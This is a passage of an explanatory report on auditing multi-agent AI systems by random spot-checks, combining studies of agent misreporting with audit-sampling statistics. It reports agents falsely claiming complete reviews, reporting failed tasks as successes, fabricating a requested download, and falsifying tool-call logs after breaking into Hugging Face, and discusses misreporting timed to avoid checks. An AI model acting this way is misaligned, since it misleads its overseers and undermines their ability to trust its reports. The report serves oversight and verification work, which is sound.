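# Spot-checking layered reports from AI agents against the underlying work

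## Layered reports and what they can be checked against

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools in a loop. It opens a file, runs a command or searches the web, reads the result, and continues. Many systems now assign several agents to one task and arrange them in layers. The agents at the bottom do the work and report on it, the agents above them write new reports based on those, and a person at the top receives a single document that may rest on thousands of actions. Spot-checking is a way to decide how far to trust that document without redoing the work. A checker picks some of the statements, traces each one to the work behind it, and draws a conclusion about the rest. Financial auditors and arms inspectors did this long before AI agents existed. How much the checker can conclude depends on what evidence there is to check a statement against and on how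 the report may have gone wrong.

### How reports travel upwards

*Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes the layered arrangement as a tree. An orchestrator at the root divides a goal among manager agents, the managers delegate to workers, and results return along the same path. The tree can be deeper. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents can start their own subagents, up to a limit of five levels according to claudefa.st, an unofficial guide.

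An agent that delegates a task sees little of the underlying work. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and returns only a summary. The subagent may have gone through dozens of files, but Anthropic explains in its developer documentation that the tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent. Designers limit what is passed on deliberately. In the framework that *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents, a subagent sifts through the material and returns only what is essential, so that the parent agent keeps room for its own reasoning.

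Some lead agents could not check the underlying work themselves even if they had the room. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) has one tool for delegating and one for finishing, and never acts on the environment. In the centralised set-up of *Agents that Matter* (2026), the lead agent reads the workers' findings in full but has no tool for searching the documents itself, so everything it learns about the task during the run comes from reports.

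The running example in this report is a company that asks whether a large body of software is ready for release. A lead agent divides the software among 10 intermediate agents. Each intermediate agent directs 20 leaf workers, and each leaf worker files a report with 5 claims, for a total of 200 leaf workers and 1,000 leaf claims. Each intermediate agent condenses the 100 claims it receives into one report, and the lead agent combines the 10 resulting reports into a final one. This system is small by the standards of 2026 but large compared with the one in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), where the lead agent starts three to five subagents in parallel and only complex research calls for more than ten.

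*Leaf work* is the lowest-level work in the hierarchy, such as reading a file, running a test or querying a database, and a *leaf worker* is an agent that does it and reports on it. An *intermediate agent* receives reports from the layer below and writes one for the layer above. A *claim* is one checkable statement in a report, such as "all 48 tests of the payment module pass", and is the unit that a checker samples. *Sibling reports* come from agents at the same layer under the same superior, like the 20 worker reports that reach one intermediate agent.

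A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, tool calls and tool results. *Provenance* is the set of recorded links from a claim to the actions and data that produced it. *Ground truth* is evidence of what an agent did or found that does not depend on the report being checked. In a *deep check*, the checker follows a sampled claim down to the leaf work and verifies it there. An *adjacent-layer check* compares a report only with the reports directly beneath it.

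### Why nobody reads everything

In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which relays these figures from the company, adds that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If both figures describe the same stream, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people look at one in every one or two million. Those 50 are the highest-priority cases, which is a sensible choice for catching trouble, but because they aren't a random sample, they can't be used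 to estimate how accurate an ordinary report is.

Human reading falls behind even where it is a routine part of the job. The Decoder, summarising an Anthropic post, reports that code review by people has become the company's new bottleneck. The 1,000-claim example is much smaller, but still too large to check in full. If a deep check takes a person ten minutes, checking every claim takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks, for work the agents may have finished in an afternoon.

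Using more agents to read agents' work produces another layered report that needs checking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe this problem in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examines a July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or more, and used AI agents to read them. Those agents often managed nested trees of sub-agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could verify only in part.

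### Kinds of ground truth

Sources of evidence differ in how much they depend on the agent that wrote the report. The less a source depends on that agent, the more strongly a match between the source and a claim supports the claim.

System state, such as the current contents of a file, a row in a database or the installed software, is the evidence that depends least on the worker's own account. If a leaf worker claims to have added an index to a database table, the checker can look at the table without relying on the worker's description of how it did so. Anthropic had success with this approach for agents that change things over many turns, judging the final state rather than each step. But much leaf work only reads, which leaves no change in state to check. An agent may also have altered the state that the checker inspects. For example, if a worker loosens a test until it passes, its claim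 that the test passes is true even though the software is still broken.

Repeating the work can check much of what system state cannot. The checker runs the test again, repeats the query or rereads the file, and compares the outcome with the claim. The checker still relies on the report to know what to repeat, so copying the worker's command also copies any flaw in it. A mismatch does not always mean the worker was wrong. Anthropic observes that agents with identical starting points may take quite different valid paths, and a web page may have changed since the first visit. Repeating a deterministic test therefore gives strong evidence, much stronger than repeating an open-ended search. Nobody wants to repeat some actions at all, such as sending a payment.

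The platform also keeps logs, in which the software that runs the agent records each tool call as it happens. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the links in such records "instrumented", because the runtime, not the agent, emits them. A log can show whether a worker ran the tests last Tuesday, which neither the present state of the system nor a fresh run can do. But a log is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it, and in the descriptions of the monitoring systems they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other protection against later changes to the logs.

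Agents can also tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face incident contained some falsified tool calls. Some agents had managed to replace part of the software that carried out their commands. The cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, though they could not exclude subtler ones. An auditor should check where a log was written as well as what it contains, because a log on a machine the agent controls is hardly more reliable than the agent's own account.

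The agent's own narrative comes last. It includes the report, the citations, any explanation the agent gives on request, and its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues label links drawn from this narrative "declared" and rank them as the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. The narrative is useful for deciding where to look, but it is not ground truth.

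### Where ground truth is a judgement

Even a perfect record settles only some claims. A log can show which step used which input, but not whether the input supports the claim. Wang and colleagues write that this "semantic layer is a judgment", which a person or a model has to make afterwards. Suppose a leaf worker reports that the login module has no serious security flaw. The log shows which files the worker opened, and a second run of the scanner produces the same three warnings. Someone must still decide whether any of the warnings is serious, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

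Anthropic's research system was hard to grade because its free-form outputs rarely have a single correct answer. Anthropic had a language model score each output against a rubric covering factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and tool use. Human testers still caught problems that the automated scoring missed, including a tendency in early versions to select content farms over academic papers.

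Whether the claim "the scanner gave three warnings, none of them serious" is true depends partly on what counts as serious. The auditor has to set a standard for such judgments before drawing the sample, or the number of false claims will vary with the reviewer. It also helps to tally the two parts of the claim separately, because a tally that mixes matters of record, such as the number of warnings, with opinions about their seriousness is hard to interpret.

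### Four ways a report goes wrong

*Misreporting* is any departure of a report from the work, by false statement or by omission, whatever the cause. The simplest form is a false leaf claim. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and turns 10.5 thousand units into 105 thousand. A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks. Because each of these agents is faithful to what it received, an adjacent-layer check would find no error in any report. Only a look at the chart would expose the mistake.

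Summarising can also make a report misleading even when every leaf claim is true. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning fragile but no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean repaired and tells residents to resume normal use. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. Anthropic compares the loss of information between stages to a "game of telephone", and suggests that subagents save their output to files and pass only a reference upward, so that an agent higher up can open the original.

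Omissions are harder to catch than false claims. If a worker saw a test fail and left the failure out, no sample from the 1,000 leaf claims can contain it. The checker has to pick a test run from the log and check whether its result appears in the report. Since any summary leaves out most of what happened, this works only with some rule about what the report should contain.

The remaining form is a false statement of how much the agents covered. A worker may describe 12 files accurately and add that it read all 40. An honest report lists what is missing. When the orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) reaches its execution limit, it returns the supported findings along with the outstanding gaps. Coverage can also be overstated in good faith. Given vague instructions, Anthropic's subagents repeated one another's searches and left other parts of the question untouched, so a superior that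 counted their reports as separate areas would have overstated the coverage. Logs are the natural evidence of coverage, because a file looks the same whether or not an agent has read it.

### Occasional and deliberate misreporting

Where false claims fall matters as much to the design of an audit as how often agents misreport, which is a question for experiments. Reid and colleagues contrast agents that fail "incompetently", through unreliability, with agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own objectives at the organisation's expense, sometimes by withholding information. An auditor needs a narrower distinction. *Deliberate misreporting* is misreporting by an agent that chooses where to misreport based on the checks it may face. All other misreporting is called *occasional* here, however frequent it is.

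By this definition, a worker that invents a test result because it ran out of time, without considering whether the result would be checked, commits an occasional error. A random check is as likely to cover that claim as any other. A worker that invents results only for modules that nobody has ever inspected is misreporting deliberately, and past checks will make its reports look more accurate than they are. The definition doesn't specify what happens inside the model.

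Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model can fail together on the same input, so even if errors are occasional, many of the false claims could be in one place. An outsider also can't always tell an error from a lie. Wijk and colleagues caught a number of mistakes by their analysis agents and noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have detected one.

### Three goals of an audit

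A checker may want to detect that something is wrong, to estimate how much is wrong, or to find every error. These goals require very different amounts of checking. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 leaf claims are false, so that the *prevalence*, the share of claims that are false, is 1%. A checker who never makes a mistake examines 500 claims at random. The *detection rate*, the probability of finding at least one false claim when some exist, is then about 99.9%, and a smaller sample could still give a high rate. The probability of finding all ten is about 0.1%. The checker can roughly estimate the total by doubling the number of false claims in the sample, and about nine times in ten the estimate will be between 6 and 14.

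Detecting one false claim is enough if that would be reason to send the whole report back. A company that wants to know whether it can rely on such reports in general, or which of two systems reports more accurately, needs to estimate how often claims are false, so the checker must choose claims at random rather than pick the suspicious ones. If any single error could do serious harm, as an unsafe change in a software release might, the checker has to find every error. Sampling can't guarantee that, so the checker has to examine all 1,000 claims and whatever the workers left out of them.

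## How often AI agents misreport their work

An auditor who expects one claim in a hundred to be false needs a much larger sample than an auditor who expects one in five. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often agents' reports depart from their work, and found rates from 3% to more than 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted as a misreport and which runs they included.

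### What counts as a misreport

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, a system for monitoring agents as they work, give a definition that needs no theory of the agent's motives. They make two yes-or-no judgments about a task $x$. The first, $\phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau)$, equals 1 if the trace $\tau$ supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second, $\phi_{\text{report}}(x,R)$, equals 1 if the final report $R$ claims or strongly implies completion. "Completion unfaithfulness" occurs when

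$$\phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau) < \phi_{\text{report}}(x,R),$$

so the report claims a completion that the trace does not support. An agent that can't open the requested file and answers from a web search instead is faithful if it discloses the switch, and unfaithful if it lets the user believe it read the file. The definition is narrower than misreporting as defined earlier. It concerns only whether the agent finished the task, so a wrong detail in the report of a finished job doesn't count, and neither does a report that understates what the agent did.

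The formula comes from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which calls the same mismatch "agentic upward deception". Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a mismatch is not evidence of intent. The same caution applies to the rates below. None of these experiments varied the chance of a check while holding the task fixed, so they can't show whether agents chose where to misreport.

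### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench in September to test whether agents did the reading they reported. In each of its five long but feasible scenarios, an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews an infrastructure configuration (100 files), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), checks a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), or plans a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519 files). Each scenario's files fit into the context window of every proprietary model tested, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models skipped any.

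Eight proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, and did not require or prohibit subagents.

A file counted as *touched* if a tool result seen by the agent or one of its subagents contained at least one line that appears in no other file. A file name in a directory listing did not count. Even by this lenient measure, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then compared the final message and saved report from each of these incomplete runs with the list of untouched files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of them (52.8%), did not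 mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, and the share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some false claims were flagrant. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions could be harder to catch. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them, so an auditor who checked that sentence against the log would pass it.

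The researchers ran the judge eight times on each incomplete review, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed completeness or merely failed to disclose the gap, so the combined figure of 80.4% is more reliable than the separate figures for each. The repeated runs didn't test whether the judge's verdicts were correct.

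The researchers had also planted 15 defects across the five scenarios, such as a disabled fraud alarm and an endpoint that returned full payment-card numbers. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, agents that left a gap unmentioned missed 42.0%, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. A false claim about coverage therefore tends to conceal real failures in the review. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but they had warned their readers. When an agent had received all the lines needed to recognise a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise.

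Touching every file is a weak standard. Of the runs that met it, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs read every line. If an agent saw one line of a file and claimed to have read the whole file, the benchmark would not count that as an overclaim.

### Reports built on subagents' work

To test the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times. They told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half of the runs, and to do everything itself in the other half. Using subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Most of that rise came from the Claude models, because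 the GPT models were already close to 100%.

Across all 600 runs in each condition, the share with misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%. The two sets of incomplete reviews also aren't directly comparable, because those that remained incomplete despite subagents may have been harder, and Claude Opus 5 had only six of them. The experiment is good evidence that agents still fail to disclose gaps when they delegate, but weaker evidence that delegating makes a given agent less honest.

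The kind of misreport changed too. Explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, while silent omissions rose from about 20% to 44%. This shift makes misreports harder for an auditor to catch by sampling claims, because a silent omission leaves no claim to check.

The judge compared the final report with everything that the lead agent and its subagents had read, so the published rates don't show whether a subagent failed to mention a gap or the lead agent left it out of the final report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, points to a third possibility, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The quoted sentence gives no frequency. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

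In a later system card, from September 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. This comparison comes from the company's own behavioural audit, and an auditor can't use it to work out how often the model makes such claims.

Lead agents sometimes do better. In one release check, Claude Fable 5 divided the work among six subagents, which together read every line of the 221 files. It then reported that it had itself rechecked every serious finding against the source. Its report listed all four planted defects.

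### Failed tasks reported as successes

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in which the agent failed its task, and called a run a "false success" if the agent claimed to have succeeded. Part of the data comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated personal apps, such as email, payments and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database, and automated tests check what changed in the apps. The agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry.

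The 75.8% figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two write "success" whenever they finish, so their entry doesn't show how the agent assessed its own work. Advani also excluded runs in which the agent stopped without writing any status. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the figure is the rate for failed runs with a meaningful status entry, not for AppWorld as a whole. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

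The other part of the data, from simulated customer-service tasks called tau2-bench, covers newer models. They failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Of these failures, 36% were false successes, 44% were honest, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It also varied by setting, from just under half of failures in airline and retail tasks to 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the outcome independently. Advani suggests that this independent check may reduce false successes, but notes that the telecom figure is based on one domain and 15 cases.

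Language models that read the record of a run were poor at spotting these cases. Advani scored these judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen comparison run. Guessing gives 0.5. On tau2-bench, where the comparison runs were genuine successes, the best of five judge models reached 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. On AppWorld, where the comparison runs were honest failures, the best score was 0.54. The judges tended to take confident closing language, or a long series of actions, as a sign that the agent had finished.

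A simple statistical classifier, trained on word patterns in labelled tau2-bench runs, scored 0.83. A person reviewing the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the runs flagged by the classifier would be false alarms. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, and they saw only the record of the run, not the database. The result is a reason to check the state of the system, where possible, instead of relying on the record.

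Agents often conceal failure when a task can't be done as asked. Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle built in, such as a broken tool or a missing document. When the tool for reading files was broken, agents answered without mentioning it 62.5% of the time on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the file opened normally but lacked the necessary information, the average was 76.4%.

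When agents were asked to download a document that didn't exist, they left the failure out of their report in 60.7% of cases, and in 45% they created a file themselves and presented it as the download. A checker who only looked for a file with the right name would miss this. GPT-5 reported the failure every time in this task, but it failed to report the problem 72.5% of the time in a similar task where the document existed and the download tool was missing.

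### Misreporting in ordinary use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and kept 16,118 after a second pass checked them for evidence. In 22.6% of these, the agent misreported the status of its own work, for example by saying that an upload or deployment had succeeded when it had not. That is about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions.

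The count is probably too low because developers don't object to false reports they believe, and those are the cases an audit is meant to find. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes that involved misreporting grew, but the number of episodes of all kinds per developer message fell. The larger share therefore doesn't show that misreporting became more frequent.

### From published rates to prevalence

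The headline rates have different denominators, so the last column of the table restates them, as far as possible, as shares of all runs in the data.

| Study and setting | Published rate | Share of what | Over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, file reviews | 80.4% | incomplete reviews | 54.6% |
| Advani, customer service | 35.6% | failed runs | 6.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, broken file reader | 62.5% | runs with the obstacle | 62.5% |
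| Tang and colleagues, coding sessions | 22.6% | episodes with an objection | 18 episodes per 100 sessions |

A rate per run also can't be read as a rate per claim, because one run can contain many claims. Suppose the 200 leaf workers in the release example, who file five claims each, behaved like the agents in OverclaimBench, where 35.9% of all runs contained explicit overclaims. About 72 workers would then make at least one false claim about what they had read, so at least 7.2% of the 1,000 leaf claims would be false. If each worker filed 100 claims instead of five, that minimum would fall to 0.36%.

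These false claims would all be statements about coverage. If each report contained one such statement, an auditor who sampled only those statements would find about 36% of them false. The agent failed to report a gap in a further 18.7% of runs, but these omissions would not raise the prevalence of false claims.

The tasks were also hard by design. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Guo and colleagues set tasks that could not be completed honestly. A leaf worker with ten files to read and working tools has less to conceal. But the tests may also understate misreporting, since a model that recognises a test may report more carefully than it would at work.

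An average over models is a poor guide for a company that runs all its workers on one model. In OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 8 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted defects when one hosting company served it and 42% when another did. Problems also persist within a project. Tang and colleagues found some breakdown between developer and agent in 52% of sessions that followed a troubled session in the same repository, and in 34% of other sessions. When errors cluster like this, a random sample of claims carries less information than its size suggests.

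For these reasons, a company can estimate how common misreporting is better by checking a small random sample of its own reports than by relying on any published rate. Until it has done that, it could reasonably plan for false claims about what the agent covered in a third of reports on long, tedious reviews, and in far fewer reports where something other than the agent confirms the outcome.

### Why agents overstate their work

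The best-supported causes are features of the instructions, because Guo and colleagues changed those and measured the effect on three models. Many of their file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Removing this requirement cut the rate of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Removing a follow-up task after the download had a smaller effect, and removing hints about the document's contents had almost none. Explicitly telling the models not to guess and to report any problem roughly halved the rate, but left it between 25% and 50%. Fixed formats are a common way to make agents' output more reliable, but a lead agent that requires them from its workers may be making those workers less likely to report failures.

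A broader explanation is that training rewards the appearance of completion. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In *specification gaming*, graders can't distinguish a convincing summary from finished work, so a model learns to produce convincing summaries. OpenAI has explained false claims by its o3 model this way, which is the most direct evidence for the idea. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, so training doesn't separate doing the work from claiming to have done it. The model's reports differ from its work only when a task becomes tedious.

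Smyth and colleagues did not test either account. The AppWorld results fit the second one poorly, since agents claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% of their failures on the hardest. But those figures come from older models and don't show how often the agents failed.

Other proposed explanations have less evidence. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat tool errors as minor glitches because an error arrives as one more line of text, but they didn't test this by making errors more prominent. Smyth and colleagues noticed that agents that approved a defective proof often restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if they had recognised a familiar argument and not read the one in front of them. This interpretation rests on only a few reports. If it is right, a checker that runs on the same model could miss the faulty step in the same way.

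Lack of ability explains only part of the misreporting. Some of the more capable models left fewer reviews incomplete, and so had fewer gaps to disclose. But within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that greater capability made a model more likely to disclose the gaps it did leave. In ordinary use, the cause often can't be determined. For 48% of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the conversation showed that the agent's account was wrong but not why.

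## Detection rates from random checks of leaf work

A company that checks a random sample of its agents' claims against the leaf work can calculate the detection rate by simple counting, without assuming anything about why the agents misreport. The figures below are for a checker who always reaches the right verdict. Real checkers sometimes miss a false claim, so their detection rates are lower.

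### Carrying out a random deep check

The checker first lists the claims to sample from, which in the release example are the 1,000 claims in the 200 worker reports. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the professional body of American accountants, warns that a sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from. An auditor who pulls payment vouchers from a filing cabinet learns nothing about vouchers that someone has removed from it. Similarly, a list compiled from what the intermediate agents passed on will lack any worker reports they discarded, as well as anything the workers left out. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of companies listed in the United States, notes that an auditor can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones, and might sample shipping documents instead.

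The list should contain single claims, not whole reports. A checker who draws a report has to verify all five of its claims, and if false claims cluster in a few reports, the checker learns less from those five than from five claims spread over the list.

Next, a computer picks 50 different numbers between 1 and 1,000. Taking whichever claims are convenient is not random selection. The GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual for US government auditors, gives the example of an inspector who examines only the poison gas shells nearest the bunker door. Taking every twentieth claim from a random starting point can also produce a skewed sample if the list has a repeating pattern. In an example from the AICPA, a payroll lists each construction crew as one leader followed by nine workers, so a selection of every tenth name contains either all the leaders or none. In the release example,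 each worker files five claims, so the selected claims would all have the same position in their reports. If workers always begin by stating how much they read, the sample will contain only such statements or none.

The checker then checks each selected claim against the leaf work behind it and records the verdict and the evidence. Sometimes this is impossible, perhaps because a log is missing. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit sampling, tells auditors to count such an item as an error if no suitable alternative check exists. If the checker swapped it for an easier claim, a worker whose records were missing could never fail. The standard allows a replacement only if the check doesn't apply to the item, as when an auditor looking for proof of payment selects a cheque that was properly cancelled.

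### The detection formula

Suppose that $K$ of the $N$ claims on the list are false and the checker examines $n$ of them, never the same one twice. The first claim is true with probability $(N-K)/N$. If it is, $N-K-1$ of the remaining $N-1$ claims are true, so the second is true with probability $(N-K-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. The probability that the checker finds no false claim is the product of these fractions:

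$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-K-i}{N-i}=\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The right-hand side can also be read as a count. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{N-K}{n}$ of them avoid every false claim. The detection rate is therefore

$$d = 1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, applies this formula to elections, where the items are precincts and the bad ones have altered vote counts. It holds wherever the false claims lie, even if they all come from one worker, as long as the checker draws claims individually and at random. For the 1,000 claims in the release example it gives these figures:

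| False claims among 1,000 | Detection rate with 50 checks | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 950 | 990 |
| 5 | 22.7% | 450 | 601 |
| 10 | 40.3% | 258 | 368 |
| 50 | 92.8% | 57 | 86 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 | 43 |

At ten minutes per check, 50 checks take a little over eight hours. Those checks will find at least one false claim most of the time if the list contains 50, but will usually find none if it contains ten. Raising the chance of finding at least one of ten false claims to 95% takes 43 hours.

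When the sample is a small part of the list, removing a few claims hardly changes the proportions, and each check misses with a probability of about $1-f$, where $f=K/N$ is the prevalence. The detection rate is then approximately

$$d \approx 1-(1-f)^n.$$

FSIS, the US food-safety inspectorate, uses this version in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). With 50 checks and a prevalence of 1%, it gives a 39.5% chance of detection, close to the exact 40.3%. The estimate is slightly low because the formula allows the same claim to be drawn twice. The error grows as the sample covers more of the list. For a 95% chance of detection at a prevalence of 1%, the approximation requires 299 checks when 258 are enough. If only one claim in 1,000 is false, it requires 2,995 checks, about three times the number of claims.

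Rivest gives a corrected formula that can be worked out on a calculator. If $K$ of $N$ items are false, checking $N(1-e^{-3/K})$ of them gives a 95% chance of detection. With ten false claims among 1,000, this comes to 260 checks after rounding up. He compared the formula with exact results for lists of up to 5,000 items and found that it was never more than four checks too high. It was one check too low in a few cases, all with a single bad item.

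### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

In the table, checking 5% of all claims catches at least one false claim anywhere from one time in 20 to almost every time, depending on how many are false. Each false claim has a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the checker needs to catch only one, so detection becomes more likely as the number of false claims grows. With $K$ false claims, the chance of missing them all is roughly $(1-n/N)^K$. If there is only one, the detection rate is exactly $n/N$, the share of the list that the checker examines, so a reporter who tells one well-placed lie is hard to catch by random checks.

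The sample would contain $nK/N$ false claims on average. When this number is 3, the chance that the sample contains none is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, so Rivest recommends a sample large enough to contain three bad items on average. By that rule, examining 1% of a list, as California's election law required, is enough only if at least 300 items are bad.

When the share of false claims is fixed, the number of checks needed grows slowly with the length of the list. If 1% of claims are false, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 225 checks on a list of 500, 258 on a list of 1,000, and 294 on a list of 10,000. The share of the list checked falls from 45% to 3%. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

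The share of claims that must be checked therefore falls as a system of agents grows, provided that the number of false claims grows with it. If a list of 10,000 claims contains only ten false ones, a 95% chance of finding at least one of them takes about 2,590 checks. At ten minutes each, that is more than 430 hours, compared with 49 hours if 100 claims are false.

A checker who knows where errors are common can also use far fewer checks. Suppose that each of the 200 workers makes one coverage statement, saying how much it read, and that 72 of these statements are false, as the overclaiming rates in OverclaimBench suggest. If every other claim is true, a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim requires 40 checks when sampling from all 1,000 claims, but only seven when sampling from the 200 coverage statements. The smaller sample covers only those statements, so the other 800 claims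 need a separate one.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the checker examines 50 claims and finds them all true. The prevalence could still be above zero, so the useful question is how high it could be without making such a result surprising. Setting the chance of a clean sample to 5% gives

$$(1-f)^{50}=0.05, \qquad f = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the prevalence. Because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$ when $f$ is small, the bound for $n$ clean checks is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 50 checks, it gives 6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For a list of 1,000 claims, the exact formula gives a slightly tighter bound of 56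 false claims, because with 57 or more, 50 checks would all come back clean less than 5% of the time.

The probability that the list has at most 56 false claims depends on both the sample and what the company knew beforehand, so the bound doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses this issue. Suppose that half of a company's agent systems make false claims at a rate of 0.1% and the other half at a rate of 5%, and that the company doesn't know which kind it is checking. After 50 clean checks, the probability that it is checking one of the worse systems is about 7%. If nine in ten of its systems were the worse kind, that probability would be 42% after the same clean sample.

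Upper bounds from separate samples shouldn't be added together. If the 50 clean checks happen to include five from each intermediate agent's 100 claims, the bound for each group is 44 false claims. Adding the ten bounds gives 440, although the bound from all 50 checks together is 56. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this compounded pessimism as a weakness of the rule of three.

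A clean sample doesn't prove that any claim outside it is true. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. Before the audit, each claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. After 50 clean checks, that chance rises slightly to 1 in 950 for each unchecked claim. Clean checks usually make the other claims more credible, but only because they suggest that the agents are accurate in general. They contain no direct evidence about whether a particular worker ran the payment tests.

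If the release depends on that one claim, the checker should verify it directly. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, and to sample only from the rest. In the release example, the checker might verify the 30 claims that could each block the release and draw a random sample from the other 970.

### Estimating how many claims are false

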